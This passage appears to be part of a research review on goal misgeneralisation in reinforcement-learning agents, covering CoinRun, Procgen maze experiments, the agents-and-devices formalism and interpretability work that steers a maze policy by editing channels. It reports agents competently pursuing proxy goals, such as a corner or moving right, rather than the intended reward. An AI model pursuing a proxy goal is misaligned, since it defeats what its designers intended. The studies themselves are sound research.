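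In Key2Door, PPO agents with normalised advantages failed the altered version. Normalisation, as well as PPO's narrower training data, may therefore have affected the results of the 2023 comparison between PPO and DQN.

Larger batches also helped agents that trained on Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion, but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze. They probably helped because larger batches are more likely to include rare events.

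How advantages help is less certain. In the Frozen T-Maze, agents trained on advantages kept using the signal throughout the maze, but they also kept taking a variety of shortest routes, while agents trained on Q-values settled on one route per signal. The agents trained on advantages may have avoided relying on location instead of the signal because rare events had more weight. Or their routes may have stayed varied enough that location never became a reliable stand-in for the signal, much as would happen with a deliberate exploration phase.

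The derivation also assumes that the estimates of Q come at least partly from the rewards the agent receives. If they came only from a network with the same blind spot, the formula would not hold. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex environments.

### Taking over from a stranger

Outside these grids, there is good evidence that agents fail off their usual routes, but less evidence that policy confounding is the reason. MuZero, for example, plans its moves using a learned model of its environment. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that this model is poor at evaluating policies unlike those it trained on. MuZero's search favours moves that its policy already makes likely, and the model is more accurate for those moves, so the weakness does less harm in practice.

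Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, tested 160 agents that control simulated robots. In each test, one agent took over a moving robot from another agent that had trained separately on the same task. The handover states came from the other agent's most successful runs, so it was possible to continue from each one. The new agent failed if the robot fell.

PPO agents controlling a humanoid robot failed 3.9% of ordinary tests. When they took over from other PPO agents that differed only in their random seeds, they failed 81.6% of the time. For SAC, an off-policy method that learns from stored experience and rewards varied behaviour, the failure rate rose from 0.9% to 38.0%, so learning from stored experience was not enough to protect the agents. With a four-legged robot, which is much harder to knock over, every method had an average failure rate of 10%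 or lower.

Each humanoid agent held the robot's upper body in its own way, and the states the agents visited barely overlapped. An agent that took over had to change the robot's posture without letting it fall.

Suau and colleagues regard this as a simple form of policy confounding, but unfamiliar postures could explain the failures equally well. Lan and colleagues didn't test which inputs the agents ignored, or whether the agents could have handled these postures earlier in training. A robot that loses its balance also has little time to recover, unlike an agent that slides to another path in a maze.

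The SAC agents' value estimates gave some warning of failure. On the humanoid, their average Q-value was 590 in states they reached themselves. After they took over from other SAC agents, it was 305 in the states they handled and 103 in those where they fell. In Amidar, by contrast, the DQN's value estimates stayed too high when it played badly.

Lan and colleagues used these estimates to improve training. They started some training runs from states that the agent had passed through earlier and that had once led to high rewards. Choosing among these states at random cut the humanoid failure rate after taking over from other SAC agents from 38.0% to 19.7%. Drawing five candidates and picking the one with the lowest current Q-value cut it to 5.8%, with the same total amount of training. Starting some runs from the states of 16 other trained agents was less effective than this on the humanoid,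 with a failure rate of 13.2%. On a one-legged hopping robot, the other agents' states worked better, with a failure rate of 2.6% compared with 9.8% for the agent's own.

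## Moving the goal and opening the wall

In the Frozen T-Maze, agents went to the wrong goal after the ice pushed them off their route. Langosco and colleagues let their agents move freely and changed the position of the goal instead. The agents had trained on 100,000 different levels, which taught them general skills, but the reward was always in the same part of the level. When the reward was somewhere else, the agents still got past obstacles and found their way through new mazes, but went to where it had been in training.

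### A coin at the end of the level

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin, which ends the episode. The agent learned with PPO from images of the game and had no memory of earlier images. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. In the test, the coin was in a random place that the agent could reach, but the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

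An agent that pays no attention to coins will still run into some of them. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often their agent would miss the coin if it were invisible, and the agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often. But it may not have been looking for the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar advantage of 3.63% and suggests that the trained agent may have been better at avoiding monsters and lava. That agent also moved past the coin without stopping.

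In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made a cleaner comparison by testing the same agents with visible and invisible coins. The agents earned almost the same reward in both cases. Shah and colleagues used a different learning algorithm and a network with memory, so the failure isn't limited to PPO or to agents without memory.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent missed far fewer coins in the test, and randomizing more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level, and these agents collected coins anywhere in the test levels.

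That result counts against unfamiliar states as the whole explanation. The agents collected coins in the first four fifths of a level, although they had never seen coins there in training. Unlike in the original training, running to the end had not guaranteed them the reward. Their success is what one would expect if the original agent had learned a proxy goal, because the new training levels made the proxy unreliable.

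### Cheese in the corner

Langosco and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Procgen's Maze game, in which a mouse looks for a piece of cheese. They trained an agent with the cheese always in the upper right corner and then tested it with the cheese in random places. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

They then trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere within a region in that corner, varying the region's size from 1 to 16. The larger the region, the better the agents did when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. But the agents continued to rely on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner was no longer a perfect strategy. Small regions may have had little effect because an agent heading for the corner would often have come across the cheese on the way.

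Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, varied how often the cheese was away from its usual top-left corner, rather than how far away it could be. Agents trained with ordinary PPO kept going to the corner until about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. The agents that missed the cheese did well when they were scored as if reaching the corner were the goal, so they hadn't simply got lost.

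Rare exceptions may not be enough to correct a policy that always goes to the corner. Suppose that returns range from 0 to 1 and that the cheese is away from the corner in a share α of the training levels. The policy is optimal in all the other levels and loses at most 1 in each exception, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. If α is 0.02, training that stops within 0.02 of the optimum may never correct the policy.

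This shows only that corner-seeking can survive training. The share of exceptions needed differs between games. In CoinRun, the smallest nonzero share that Langosco and colleagues tried, 2%, was enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that about 1% was enough in another maze, where the cheese was usually on a dish. With fewer exceptions, agents went to the dish when the two were apart. The proxy goal there was an object rather than a corner, so goal misgeneralisation doesn't require a border.

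An agent can also be at a stage between pursuing the corner and pursuing the cheese, where it finds the cheese in some places but misses it in others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents in one maze, with the same starting cell and 122 different cheese positions. Agents that had trained with more exceptions succeeded in more of these positions.

Training with the goal in a corner can also produce an agent that fails when the map changes, rather than one that competently pursues the wrong goal. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a series of simple, readable tests, trained on a map where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. When the researchers moved the goal or the lava, the agent got stuck. They present this as goal misgeneralisation, but by the distinction used here it is a capability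 failure. The agent had learned rules that worked on one map, whereas the agents in the other experiments had to navigate thousands of different levels.

### A wall the agent can walk through

The CoinRun agent might have learned to go to the wall at the end of the level or simply to move right. If the wall is solid, both would bring the agent to the same place and keep it there, so even many collisions with the wall wouldn't show which it had learned. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities by making the wall permeable.

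They first examined the agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward. They collected 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin, and compared the critic's average estimates. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

They also calculated which parts of the image most influenced the critic's estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. This method doesn't reliably show whether an object raises or lowers the estimate, so the comparison of average values is stronger evidence.

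In all 114 cases where the agent reached the permeable wall, it walked through and kept moving right. If the actor, which chooses the moves, had the same target as the critic, the agent should have stopped at the wall or come back after passing through it. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked at about the 35th step, when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training.

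"Move right" explains this behaviour, but "go to the wall and stay there" does not. The test doesn't completely rule out the wall as a target, because an agent that only had to touch it once could have done anything afterwards. But that explanation needs a further reason why the agent always continued to the right, which "move right" predicts on its own.

The way PPO works helps explain the mismatch. The actor and the critic share the convolutional layers that process the image, but they have separate output layers and learn different things. In training, the reward always came beside the end wall, so the critic could predict it as well from the wall as from the coin. For the actor, moving right was usually a good action, including the final step into the coin. The episode then ended, so the actor never learned to stop at the wall.

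A trained PPO agent doesn't use its critic to choose moves, so the actor's behavior and the critic's values can differ indefinitely. This couldn't happen in the same way in a DQN, which has no separate actor. Langosco and colleagues conclude that an actor might pursue a proxy goal even if its critic had learned the correct values. Conversely, the critic can mislead anyone who tries to infer the agent's goal from it. Here, its estimates would have suggested that the agent was going to stay at the wall.

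This is the most direct test of what an agent does at a boundary. The agent behaved at the wall as it had throughout the level.

### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues wanted a definition of goal misgeneralisation that didn't depend on an observer's impression that an agent was acting competently. They based it on a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The method follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that it makes sense to describe something as having goals when doing so helps predict what it does.

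The method compares two explanations of a path τ. In one, an *agent* chose its moves to reach some goal R. In the other, a *device* d followed fixed rules such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". Since the observer doesn't know which goal or which rules are involved, each explanation is an average over many possibilities, weighted by how likely each seemed beforehand:

p(τ | agent) = Σ p(τ | R) × prior(R)

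p(τ | device) = Σ p(τ | d) × prior(d)

If agents and devices are equally likely to begin with, the probability that the path came from an agent is

P(agent | τ) = p(τ | agent) / [p(τ | agent) + p(τ | device)]

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a grid with four coloured balloons as possible goals. A path straight to a balloon counted as an agent's, and so did one that took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident. A path that turned whenever it met a wall counted as a device's, because that simple rule explains the path better than a goal of avoiding walls does.

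Langosco and colleagues applied the method to the 20-by-20 grid they had used to illustrate the two kinds of failure. Every accessible cell was a possible goal, with equal weight. The devices could respond only to their last move and the type of cell in front of them. In the results, a smaller number in the middle columns means a better explanation:

| Path | −log p, agent | −log p, device | P(agent) |
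|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, direct path to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, direct path to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, random steps until the path meets the memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, direct path to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

In the second row, which represents goal misgeneralisation, the path is about eight million times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. In the third row, which represents a capability failure, the path is only about 14 times as probable under the device explanation as under the agent explanation, and neither explains random steps well.

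The successful policy in the last row gets the same 0.9999 as the misgeneralising one, because both walk directly to a goal. The definition of goal misgeneralisation therefore also requires the reward in the test to be low, but it doesn't specify how low. One possible benchmark is the expected reward if no agent were acting, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) calls the baseline value.

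Langosco and colleagues generated all four kinds of path by rule, so the table shows that the formula can identify the behaviours they had in mind. They didn't apply it to the trained CoinRun or maze agents. That would require a list of possible goals and a prior probability for each, which are hard to justify outside a small grid. The calculation also quickly becomes intractable as environments grow.

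The choice of devices matters as much as the choice of goals. A device that responds only to the cell in front of it can't plan a route through a maze. If the list of devices included programs that plan, a device could imitate any agent. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer's assumptions and describe it as a subjective probability.

### A goal or a habit of moving right

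The same method can be used to ask whether "move right" is a goal at all. Suppose that something starts at the left border of an empty 20-by-20 grid, facing right, and takes 19 steps to the right border. Of the 400 possible goal cells, only the last cell on the path explains it well. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent makes the best move with some unknown probability. Averaged over all values from 0 to 1, the probability of 19 correct moves in a row is 1/20. This gives

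p(τ | agent) ≈ 1/400 × 1/20 ≈ 0.00013

A device needs only one rule, which says what to do when its last move was to the right and the cell ahead is empty. Averaging over all the ways to divide probability between the four moves gives

p(τ | device) = 6 / (20 × 21 × 22) ≈ 0.00065

The probability of an agent is only about 16%, so a straight walk to the border is weak evidence of a goal. A fixed habit explains it at least as well. CoinRun is more complicated than an empty grid, since the agent has to jump over obstacles and dodge enemies. But these skills would help any agent that moves right, so they don't show that it is trying to reach a particular place.

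In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) explain why calling such a habit a goal can be uninformative. They measure how much better an observer can predict a policy by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. A mouse that can go left or right scores 0.19 if it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and 0.69 if it always does, which is the maximum for one choice between two options. But if a goal can refer to the policy's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. An agent that always moves right would get it for the goal of moving right, which only restates what the agent does.

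The case that the agent has a goal is stronger in the corner maze. Procgen builds its mazes so that there is exactly one route between any two cells, and the way to the upper right corner often leads left or down. An agent that only moved up or right would get stuck in a dead end. To reach the corner in maze after maze, the agent has to respond to the walls it sees.

It is still unclear what that goal is. The agent might be going to the corner, to the place where the cheese used to be, or as far up and right as the maze allows. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that this kind of ambiguity can't be fully resolved. Even a mouse that reliably finds cheese might be after that particular piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. They conclude that goal-directedness is only a sign of how well a model fits the system it describes, not an objective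 property that one can measure.

MacDermott and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in a small grid with a cliff. When they widened the region that earned the reward, the reward explained the best policy less well, but a narrower goal of reaching just the nearest rewarded cells still explained it well. Similarly, an agent trained with the cheese anywhere in a large region might have a narrower target than the reward suggests.

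An experiment can still rule out particular descriptions. The permeable wall counted against "go to the wall and stay there", which had fitted everything the agent did at a solid wall. A similar test would extend the maze beyond its old upper right corner. An agent going to that location should stop there, while one going as far up and right as possible should continue.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it was always useful to collect keys. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent often collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key symbols in the top right corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already had. An observer who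 knew only the agent's position might have wrongly thought that its goal was the corner, or that it was stuck.

Describing agents as having goals is most useful when it predicts choices the observer hasn't yet seen. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 108 maze agents that had learned to fetch objects of particular colours and shapes. They offered each agent pairs of objects, much as Langosco and colleagues had made an agent choose between colour and shape. They scored every object based on some of the agent's choices, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right for about 90% of pairs, even though training had not required the agents to be this consistent.

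## Looking inside one maze-solving agent

A maze agent's choices can show that it prefers a corner to the cheese, but not how its network arrives at that preference. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) investigated this by examining the internals of one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the agent always started at the bottom left, and the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes fetches it and sometimes goes to the top right.

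### Forecasts made before the results

Before publishing any results, Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) asked readers of an online forum to forecast what they would find. Four readers estimated the probability that the network had a single goal it planned towards, and none went above 10%. The team agreed with them in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the forum post that first presented the results. But the number of goals an agent has depends partly on how the agent is described, and the team both asked the question and judged the answer.

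Forecasts about behaviour were easier to check. One reader gave a 90% probability that the agent would fetch the cheese more often when the cheese was closer to the top right corner, and this was the strongest influence the team found. Another expected the agent to go for any cheese within about five cells and ignore the rest, but in the test mazes the chance of reaching the cheese fell gradually with distance.

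Readers gave probabilities of 10% to 35% that the team could steer the agent by hand to a range of places by changing at most 0.01% of the network's internal values. That limit is about three values in the layer the team eventually edited. Changing a single value was often enough, though not for every destination. The team didn't run the exact test that readers were asked about, so nobody can say whose forecast was right.

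### Cheese or corner

Mini and colleagues ran the agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes. Since Procgen's mazes have only one route between any two cells, the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner start out together and may later separate. The cell where they separate is the *decision square*. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, there is no decision square, and the agent's path doesn't show which of the two it was heading for. The researchers dropped these mazes and those where the cheese was in its training region, which left 5,239.

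The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes. Always guessing "reaches the cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time, so any better prediction has to use something about the maze. Mini and colleagues used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. They fitted it on 80% of the mazes and tested it on the rest, repeating this with ten different splits. Using three distances, the regression predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of the three distances was greater.

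| Distances in the regression | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without the straight-line distance from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without the number of steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |
| None (always "reaches the cheese") | 71.4% |

The distance from the cheese to the top-right corner matters most. In one maze described by Turner and colleagues, the agent makes a four-cell detour to pick up cheese near that corner. In another, the cheese is further from the corner, and the agent passes it by although the detour is only two cells.

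No set of distances could predict every run, because the agent samples its moves at random from its policy and might go to the cheese on one run and to the corner on the next.

### Why straight-line distance is surprising

Among mazes with equally long routes to the cheese, the regression predicts that the agent is more likely to reach cheese that is closer in a straight line. Straight-line distance would make no difference to an agent that maximised discounted reward, because only the number of steps to the cheese would matter. Mini and colleagues conclude that the sight of nearby cheese draws the agent towards it, even though the agent always sees the whole maze.

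The architecture makes this plausible. Convolutional filters are small, so information moves only a short distance across the image per layer, but walls don't block it. Cheese on the other side of a wall can therefore affect the network's values at the agent's position within a few layers, but to determine how many steps away the cheese is, the network has to trace the route. Nobody has shown that this is the reason, though.

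The effect of straight-line distance is less certain than the other two. Straight-line distance and number of steps have a correlation of 0.886, so few mazes let the regression separate their effects. Mini and colleagues write that their conclusions held in a second set of 10,000 mazes, but in the forum discussion the team reported that straight-line distance to the cheese didn't help in some regressions on that set. They also analysed 12 other networks from Langosco and colleagues, each trained with the cheese in a top right region of a different size. In all 13 networks, including the original, the agent was less likely to reach the cheese if the route was longer or the cheese was further from the corner. Greater straight-line distance from the decision square lowered the chance of reaching the cheese in only nine networks, had no effect in three and raised it in one.

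### What a regression can't establish

A regression can find that two things vary together without showing that one causes the other. For example, an agent could reach distant cheese less often even if distance did not affect its choice to pursue the cheese. An agent that makes the correct move 98% of the time completes a five-move route without a mistake in 90% of attempts, but a 30-move route in only 55%.

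The team checked this by editing mazes by hand to lengthen the route to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same. They then looked at the agent's move probabilities at the decision square, so that later mistakes couldn't affect the result. The agent became much less likely to turn towards the cheese. Edits that changed only the straight-line distance were harder to make and gave mixed results.

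The first version of the analysis also shows how correlated measurements can mislead. It included a fourth distance, from the decision square to the corner, and the agent seemed more likely to choose the cheese when this distance was larger. The team had expected the opposite. One reader suggested that a distant corner is less attractive, just as distant cheese is. In later analyses, the direction of the effect changed depending on which other distances were in the regression, so the team dropped it as a statistical artefact.

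### Neither the cheese nor the corner

The regression groups together all runs that miss the cheese, but not all of them end in the corner. In one maze, the agent settles in a dead end well below the corner. Turner and colleagues at first dismissed such cases as exceptions, then decided that "get the cheese" and "go to the top right" don't fully describe the agent's goals. The dead end is hard to classify as either kind of failure. The agent's preferred moves from much of the maze lead there, so it isn't wandering, but the spot has no obvious target.

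Its attraction to the corner can also disappear. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024) describes the same agent in a 15-by-15 maze with no inner walls and no cheese. Near the edges it heads for the upper right corner, but in the middle its preferred moves show no clear direction.

This is one of the few results that compare border cells with interior cells when the whole maze is unfamiliar, and the agent acts with more purpose at the border. Familiarity could still explain the difference. In Procgen's mazes, every open cell has at least one wall among the eight cells around it. In an empty maze, cells at the edge still have a wall next to them, but cells in the middle have none, which never happened in training. The evidence is limited to arrow plots for a single maze size, and the experiment didn't test what caused the pattern.

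### Eleven channels that track the cheese

To look for the source of these choices, Mini and colleagues examined the network's internal computations. The network takes a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the maze as input. Fifteen convolutional layers process the picture, and fully connected layers then turn the result into a probability for each move. Each convolutional layer produces a stack of maps called *channels*. About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of values called *activations*, for a total of 32,768 activations.

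Grietzer looked through these channels and noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. When the cheese moved, the positive values moved with it. The team inspected the other channels and found ten more that tracked the cheese in the same way.

A channel can track something without affecting what the agent does. Mini and colleagues used *activation resampling* to test whether the eleven channels affect the agent's behavior. They ran the network on a second maze and saved the values of these channels. Then they ran it on the original maze, stopped halfway through the calculation, replaced the eleven channels' values with the saved ones, and let the remaining layers finish. The other 117 channels kept their values from the original maze.

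If the eleven channels carry only the position of the cheese, swapping in their values from another maze should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, however much the walls differ. When the cheese is in different places, the agent should act as if the cheese had moved. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most probable move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

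The gap between 40% and 11% is good evidence that the channels inform the agent's choice about where the cheese is. But the 11% means that they also carry something else. Another measurement makes this clearer. The researchers averaged the change in move probabilities over every open cell of 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
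| Eleven other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

By this measure, most of the effect of the eleven channels remains when the cheese position is the same. Mini and colleagues admit that this result is weaker than they would expect if the channels carried only the cheese's position. They suspect they happened to pick channels with a large influence in general. The average also includes many corridor cells where the agent has little to decide, so a large change at the few cells that matter would barely affect it.

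### Steering the agent by editing one value

A stronger test is to write a false cheese position into the network. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 alone. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze matching the edited activation. At other times it ignored the edit, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

To measure how well this works, they took the cheese out of the maze and made each open cell the target in turn. For a target n moves from the start, they multiplied the probabilities that the agent makes each correct move and took the nth root:

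score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

The score is a typical probability per move, so a longer route doesn't by itself lower it. An agent that chose at random among its five actions (the four moves and standing still) would score 0.2. On 13-by-13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647. Editing all eleven channels, with a smaller value of +1.0 in each, raised the average to 0.695.

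Even at these scores, the edits don't give full control over where the agent goes. An agent with a score of 0.647 for a target ten moves away has only a 1.3% chance of walking there without a wrong move or pause. With a score of 0.695, the chance is 2.6%. The agent would reach the target more often than this, because it can recover from a wrong move.

Placing real cheese on the target worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-tracking parts they didn't find. Alternatively, a single raised value may poorly imitate the pattern that real cheese produces in the same channels.

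The edits also worked less well for targets further from the route between the start and the top right corner. In the forum discussion, a member of the team guessed that editing eleven activations would succeed about 50% of the time for the top left corner and 14% for the bottom right, but hadn't measured this. Even when the target was far from the usual route, an edit made the agent more likely to reach it. The agent's tendency to go to the top right seems to compete with the false cheese in the same way as it does with real cheese.

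### A wish for cheese or a belief about it

A reader of the forum post argued that editing these channels changes the agent's information about where the cheese is, rather than its motivation to reach it. Moving the cheese should change that information, so a channel that follows the cheese probably holds it. Such an edit would be less useful for controlling a more capable agent, because its plans could respond to false information in ways that are hard to predict. The team replied that any motivation must ultimately consist of simple parts like these, and that different cheese channels seem to make the agent more likely to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions.

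Another of their experiments fits the reader's view. The team ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and called the difference in activations the *cheese vector*. In tests on 100 mazes, subtracting this vector throughout an episode made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. In many mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. A cheese vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two cells of the same position. This fits the idea that subtracting the vector removes the sight of cheese at one place, because reducing the agent's desire for cheese should work wherever the cheese is. The explanation is incomplete, however, because subtracting the vector and removing the cheese had different effects in a few mazes.

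Turner also made a vector for the corner by comparing a maze with a copy in which a path led further up into the top right. Adding this vector sent the agent to the corner in several mazes, including the one where it normally settled in the dead end. Subtracting it did not make the agent avoid the corner. When Turner took the vector from a small maze and added it in a large one, the agent went to the middle of the large maze. Small mazes sit in the centre of the picture, surrounded by solid wall, so their top right corner is close to the middle of a large maze. The vector may therefore represent a position on the screen as much as the idea of a corner.

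### Where the wrong turns come from

The experiments on the eleven channels show how the network uses the position of the cheese, but not why it so often takes the route to the corner. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* (2023) investigates this question near the output of the same network. It compares two mazes that differ by a single wall, so that the agent must go up to reach the cheese in the first and right in the second. In the last convolutional layer, the activations of channel 121 added up to 36.7 in the first maze and 1.9 in the second.

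In mazes like those in training, a total above 30 means the way to the cheese is almost certainly up. When the cheese is placed elsewhere, the total is no longer reliable, but the later layers still use it as a signal to go up. When the total was above 30 at a decision square, the agent went up in about 95% of these unfamiliar mazes and usually missed the cheese.

Channel 73 does the same for "right". These are the results at decision squares where its total was above 30:

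| | Cheese in its training region | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The way to the cheese is right | 98% | 33% |
| The agent goes right | 98% | 98% |

The agent responds to the signal in the same way in both cases, but the signal's meaning has changed. In training, the routes to the cheese and the corner rarely separated until the agent was close to both, so a channel that pointed to either could work equally well. When the cheese and the corner lie in different directions, the channel often points to the corner.

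To check that channel 121 influences the agent, the researcher set it to zero throughout 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 cells with the cheese in the bottom right corner. The agent found the cheese in 52% of them, compared with 40% when the channel worked normally. Of all the mazes, 15.7% changed from failure to success and 3.5% changed from success to failure.

This shows that the channel pushes the agent upwards, which is harmful when the cheese is at the bottom. Removing the channel might not help in general, since an agent with a weaker tendency to go up would presumably do worse when the cheese is above it. The problem also isn't confined to a few channels. Several others in the same layer signal directions, and when the researcher set 16 important ones to zero in one maze, the agent still headed for the cheese.

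Such clear direction signals may also depend on the type of maze. In Procgen's mazes, many open cells have walls on two opposite sides, so the agent can move only along one line. The researcher suspects that a network trained on less regular mazes might not develop a channel that represents only "up".

### Does the network lack the information?

*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* tests whether the agent passes distant cheese because the network loses track of it. The test uses *probes*, simple statistical models that predict a fact from a network's activations. In an empty maze, probes on most of the network's layers detected almost perfectly whether there was any cheese, however far away it was. Even at the last step, where the network produces its move probabilities, they were right 90% of the time.

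But the cheese changed the agent's preferred moves only when the agent was near it. In the later layers, the cheese's effect on the activations shrank considerably once the agent was about four cells away diagonally. The network therefore represents distant cheese without acting on it. However, a probe can detect information that the network never uses, and an empty maze is very unlike the training mazes.

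### One goal or several

Turner and colleagues interpret these results using *shard theory*. In this theory, reinforcement learning gives an agent many separate influences on its decisions, called shards, and each becomes more active in situations like those where it led to reward. The maze agent would have one shard for cheese and another for the top-right corner. In training, the cheese was always near the corner, and the agent was usually near both when it had to choose between them. The cheese shard should therefore weaken as any of these distances grows, which is roughly what the regression shows.

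They also use the results to criticise the idea that training selects whichever goal earns the most reward. An agent that pursued only cheese would have done at least as well in training, but this one also developed a tendency to head towards the corner. A reader answered that few people hold such a simple view of training. A network that had memorised every training maze would also earn the maximum reward, and nobody expects that to be the usual result.

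The regression results are consistent with either one goal or several. The team suggested a single objective that would explain its two firmest findings. Suppose an agent receives a small reward on every step for being close to the top right and a fixed bonus for reaching the cheese, and discounts future rewards. It would be less likely to pursue cheese far from the corner, because fetching it means spending time where the reward per step is lower. It would also be less likely to pursue cheese at the end of a long route. This objective doesn't explain why straight-line distance from the decision square should matter, but that effect is the least certain of the three.

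The experiments on the network's activations give more support to the idea that the agent has several goals. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector each had its own effect, and doing both at once combined them, so the two tendencies apparently depend on partly separate computations. But a single objective with two terms could have the same structure, in which case the disagreement is mainly about which description is more useful.

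Other readers questioned whether a small network trained on such a simple task can reveal much about more capable agents. The team answered that the network was already large for the task, since another that Langosco and colleagues had trained with a quarter as many channels per layer also learned to reach the cheese every time. This shows that the network was not too small to learn the training task, but it doesn't address the simplicity of the task, which the team agreed was a reason for caution.

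A different algorithm might also produce a different agent. One reader proposed DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and uses it to train a policy. The reader offered even odds that a DreamerV3 agent given the same training would reach the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes. A member of the team would have been somewhat surprised by a result that high. The discussion ended without anyone running the experiment. The two partly agreed that the agent would probably pursue the cheese more consistently if the training cheese appeared in 25 random cells scattered across the maze instead of in a 5-by-5 block.

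### Evidence from other networks

The cheese vector worked in nearly all of the 14 other networks from the same set, so it doesn't depend on a peculiarity of this one. Before the test, Turner predicted with 80% confidence that it would clearly work in at least seven. One exception was the network trained with the cheese always in the corner cell, which never went out of its way for cheese, so there was nothing to suppress. The other was the network trained on a 2-by-2 region, where the result was ambiguous. Mini also trained new networks with the same architecture and found similar behaviour. But the original team ran these checks, and all the networks used the same architecture and maze generator.

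Nobody appears to have repeated the analysis of the channels in 2025 or 2026. Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the maze task in new code for their 2025 experiments, but they studied how training affects behaviour and didn't examine the networks' channels. Their mazes have a fixed size and randomly placed blocks, so there can be more than one route to the cheese. Anyone repeating the regression there would first have to redefine the decision square.

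*MultiSTEVE-1s* (2026) is a collection of 140 agents that play Minecraft, released with more than 1,000 training checkpoints and analysis tools. All are versions of an OpenAI agent that attacked villagers standing under leaves, apparently because it mistook the villagers for tree trunks. They have the same training settings and differ only in controlled sources of randomness, so researchers can check whether a channel they find in one agent also appears in the others.

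## Comparing hundreds of retrained agents

### A yellow gem or a red line

In another version of the Procgen maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze. In the test, they replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Favouring a particular corner or direction would not help, so the agent had to choose between its old goal's colour and its shape. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem.

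With 102 runs, the margin of error is about six percentage points, but this only accounts for luck in the choice of test mazes. Another agent, trained in the same way from a different *random seed*, might prefer the red line. The seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. Here it determines the network's initial weights and the mazes it trains on. Langosco and colleagues report consistent results across several seeds, but several agents are too few to show how much agents vary.

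In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on data like the training data. Retraining with new seeds helps separate two kinds of failure. If a model can only do well in training by relying on a misleading clue, every retrained model should fail in the same way. If there are other ways to do well in training, retrained models may fail in different ways, though they may also all fail alike because networks of the same type tend to learn the same things easily.

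In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ritter, Barrett and colleagues trained 15 image-recognition networks that differed only in their seeds. They then tested whether each matched an object with one of the same shape or one of the same colour. All 15 were almost equally accurate at their original task, and all tended to match by shape, but the strength of that preference depended on the seed. The networks chose the shape match 62.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points between networks.

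### A thousand agents in a smaller maze

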